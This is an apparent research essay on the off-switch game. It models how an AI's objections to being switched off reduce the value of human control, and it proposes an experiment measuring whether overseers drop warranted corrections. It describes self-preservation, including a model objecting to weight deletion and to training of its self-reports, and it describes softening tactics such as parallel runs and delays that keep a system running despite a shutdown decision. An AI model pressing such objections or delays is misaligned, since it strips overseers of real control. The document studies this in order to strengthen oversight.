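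Human control adds 4 to the expected value when the human is always right and 2 when the human is right 80% of the time. It does more harm than good when the human is right less than 60% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what people want, and knows that they choose badly, has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done.

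The original game models human error as random, with mistakes more likely when little is at stake. It doesn't include persuasion, but one can extend the example by letting the robot object whenever the human is about to switch it off. Suppose the human who is right 80% of the time gives way to half of these objections, whether or not the plan is good. The human then allows 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. The expected value falls from 4 to 3, which halves the value that human control adds.

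If the human gives way to half of the robot's objections when the plan is good and to none when it is bad, the value rises to 4.6. If the human always gives way, the value falls to 2, the same as if the robot had never asked, because the off switch still works but no longer affects what happens.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' more general result has the same implication. When the robot's uncertainty about the plan follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

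incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The term π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow a plan as its value rises, and Pr(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Both terms and the incentive are zero if the human allows every plan the robot favours. Unlike an AI with other aims, a robot that wanted to learn what is good for people would therefore have a reason not to talk them out of their own judgment, because it would then learn nothing from their agreement.

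### Whether giving way is a failure

An overseer can be wrong about a correction, and the AI's objection may identify the mistake. When Mythos 5.1 objected to having its self-reports trained, it argued, "It corrupts exactly the evidence you say you're trying to gather here." This is a sensible point whatever the model's motives, because a developer who trained a model to report contentment would learn less from its reports. Dismissing the objection because it came from the model would mean ignoring a valid argument about research methods.

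Overseers may be right to refuse other objections even if they seem reasonable. The same model objects to deleting its weights, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models. Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI might copy them out. He thinks Anthropic shouldn't have made the commitment. A developer who accepts the objection in ordinary times could find it harder to delete a model in an emergency.

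Persuasion is dangerous because it can leave overseers with formal authority but no influence over the outcome, even if they never drop a correction. Kane and colleagues' scoring guide treats suggestions to run the old and new systems in parallel, or to revisit the decision next quarter, as ways of softening a shutdown. If an overseer agrees to several such delays, the system keeps running even though the decision to shut it down was never reversed.

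Reversing a decision when an AI objects is a failure only if the overseer would have reversed it just as readily for a bad objection. The reversal rate alone can't show this. A rate of zero doesn't prove that oversight works either, because an overseer who ignores every objection will carry out every mistaken correction.

Some safeguards could preserve useful objections while reducing the pressure on the overseer. Levy and colleagues discuss rewriting an AI's message in neutral language and requiring several people to approve important decisions. They also found that, on questions with a right answer, language models could generally detect manipulation by other models when they had the underlying documents, but not without them. A monitor that sees only the AI's argument may therefore be as easy to mislead as the overseer.

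### An experiment that would test it

In a direct test, experimenters would recruit software engineers to supervise an AI agent over several sessions. The agent would first do useful work, so that the engineers had some experience of its abilities. The engineers would then review evidence of possible faults and decide whether to restrict, retrain or switch off the agent, recording each decision and their confidence in it. The experimenters would plant the faults, so they would know which corrections were warranted.

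Before carrying out the correction, each participant would receive one of these responses at random:

- no objection, only a prompt to confirm the decision
- a bare statement that the correction is a mistake
- an argued objection that openly mentions the agent's wish to continue
- the same argument presented as practical advice, without that wish
- the same practical advice attributed to a colleague or to an AI with no stake in the decision
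- a plea that gives no evidence about the fault.

The confirmation prompt would show how often people change their minds just because they have a second chance. Comparing identical advice from the agent and from a source with no stake would show whether people give an AI's advice less weight because it has an interest in its own future. The experimenters would also vary whether participants learned afterwards which corrections had been warranted.

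The scoring guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) could be adapted to classify the agent's responses. It distinguishes an AI that mildly asks the user once to reconsider and then accepts the decision from one that argues against the shutdown, pleads, or asks the user to lobby on its behalf. In open conversations, this would show which behaviour had changed people's decisions.

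The main result would be two reversal rates, one for warranted corrections and one for mistaken ones. The experimenters should count delays and weakened corrections separately from complete reversals. If each participant made one decision, the study would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every combination of response, feedback and fault would therefore be expensive, so comparing the agent with a source that has no stake would be a sensible place to start.

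Hired engineers would still differ from staff at an AI company. Levy and colleagues note that such staff are hard to recruit and that studying gradual persuasion may require many interactions, which raises practical and ethical problems. A company could run a smaller version of the study internally, using its own procedures and faults planted in a test system. Before having to rely on its overseers' judgment, it would then learn whether they drop mistaken corrections more often than warranted ones.
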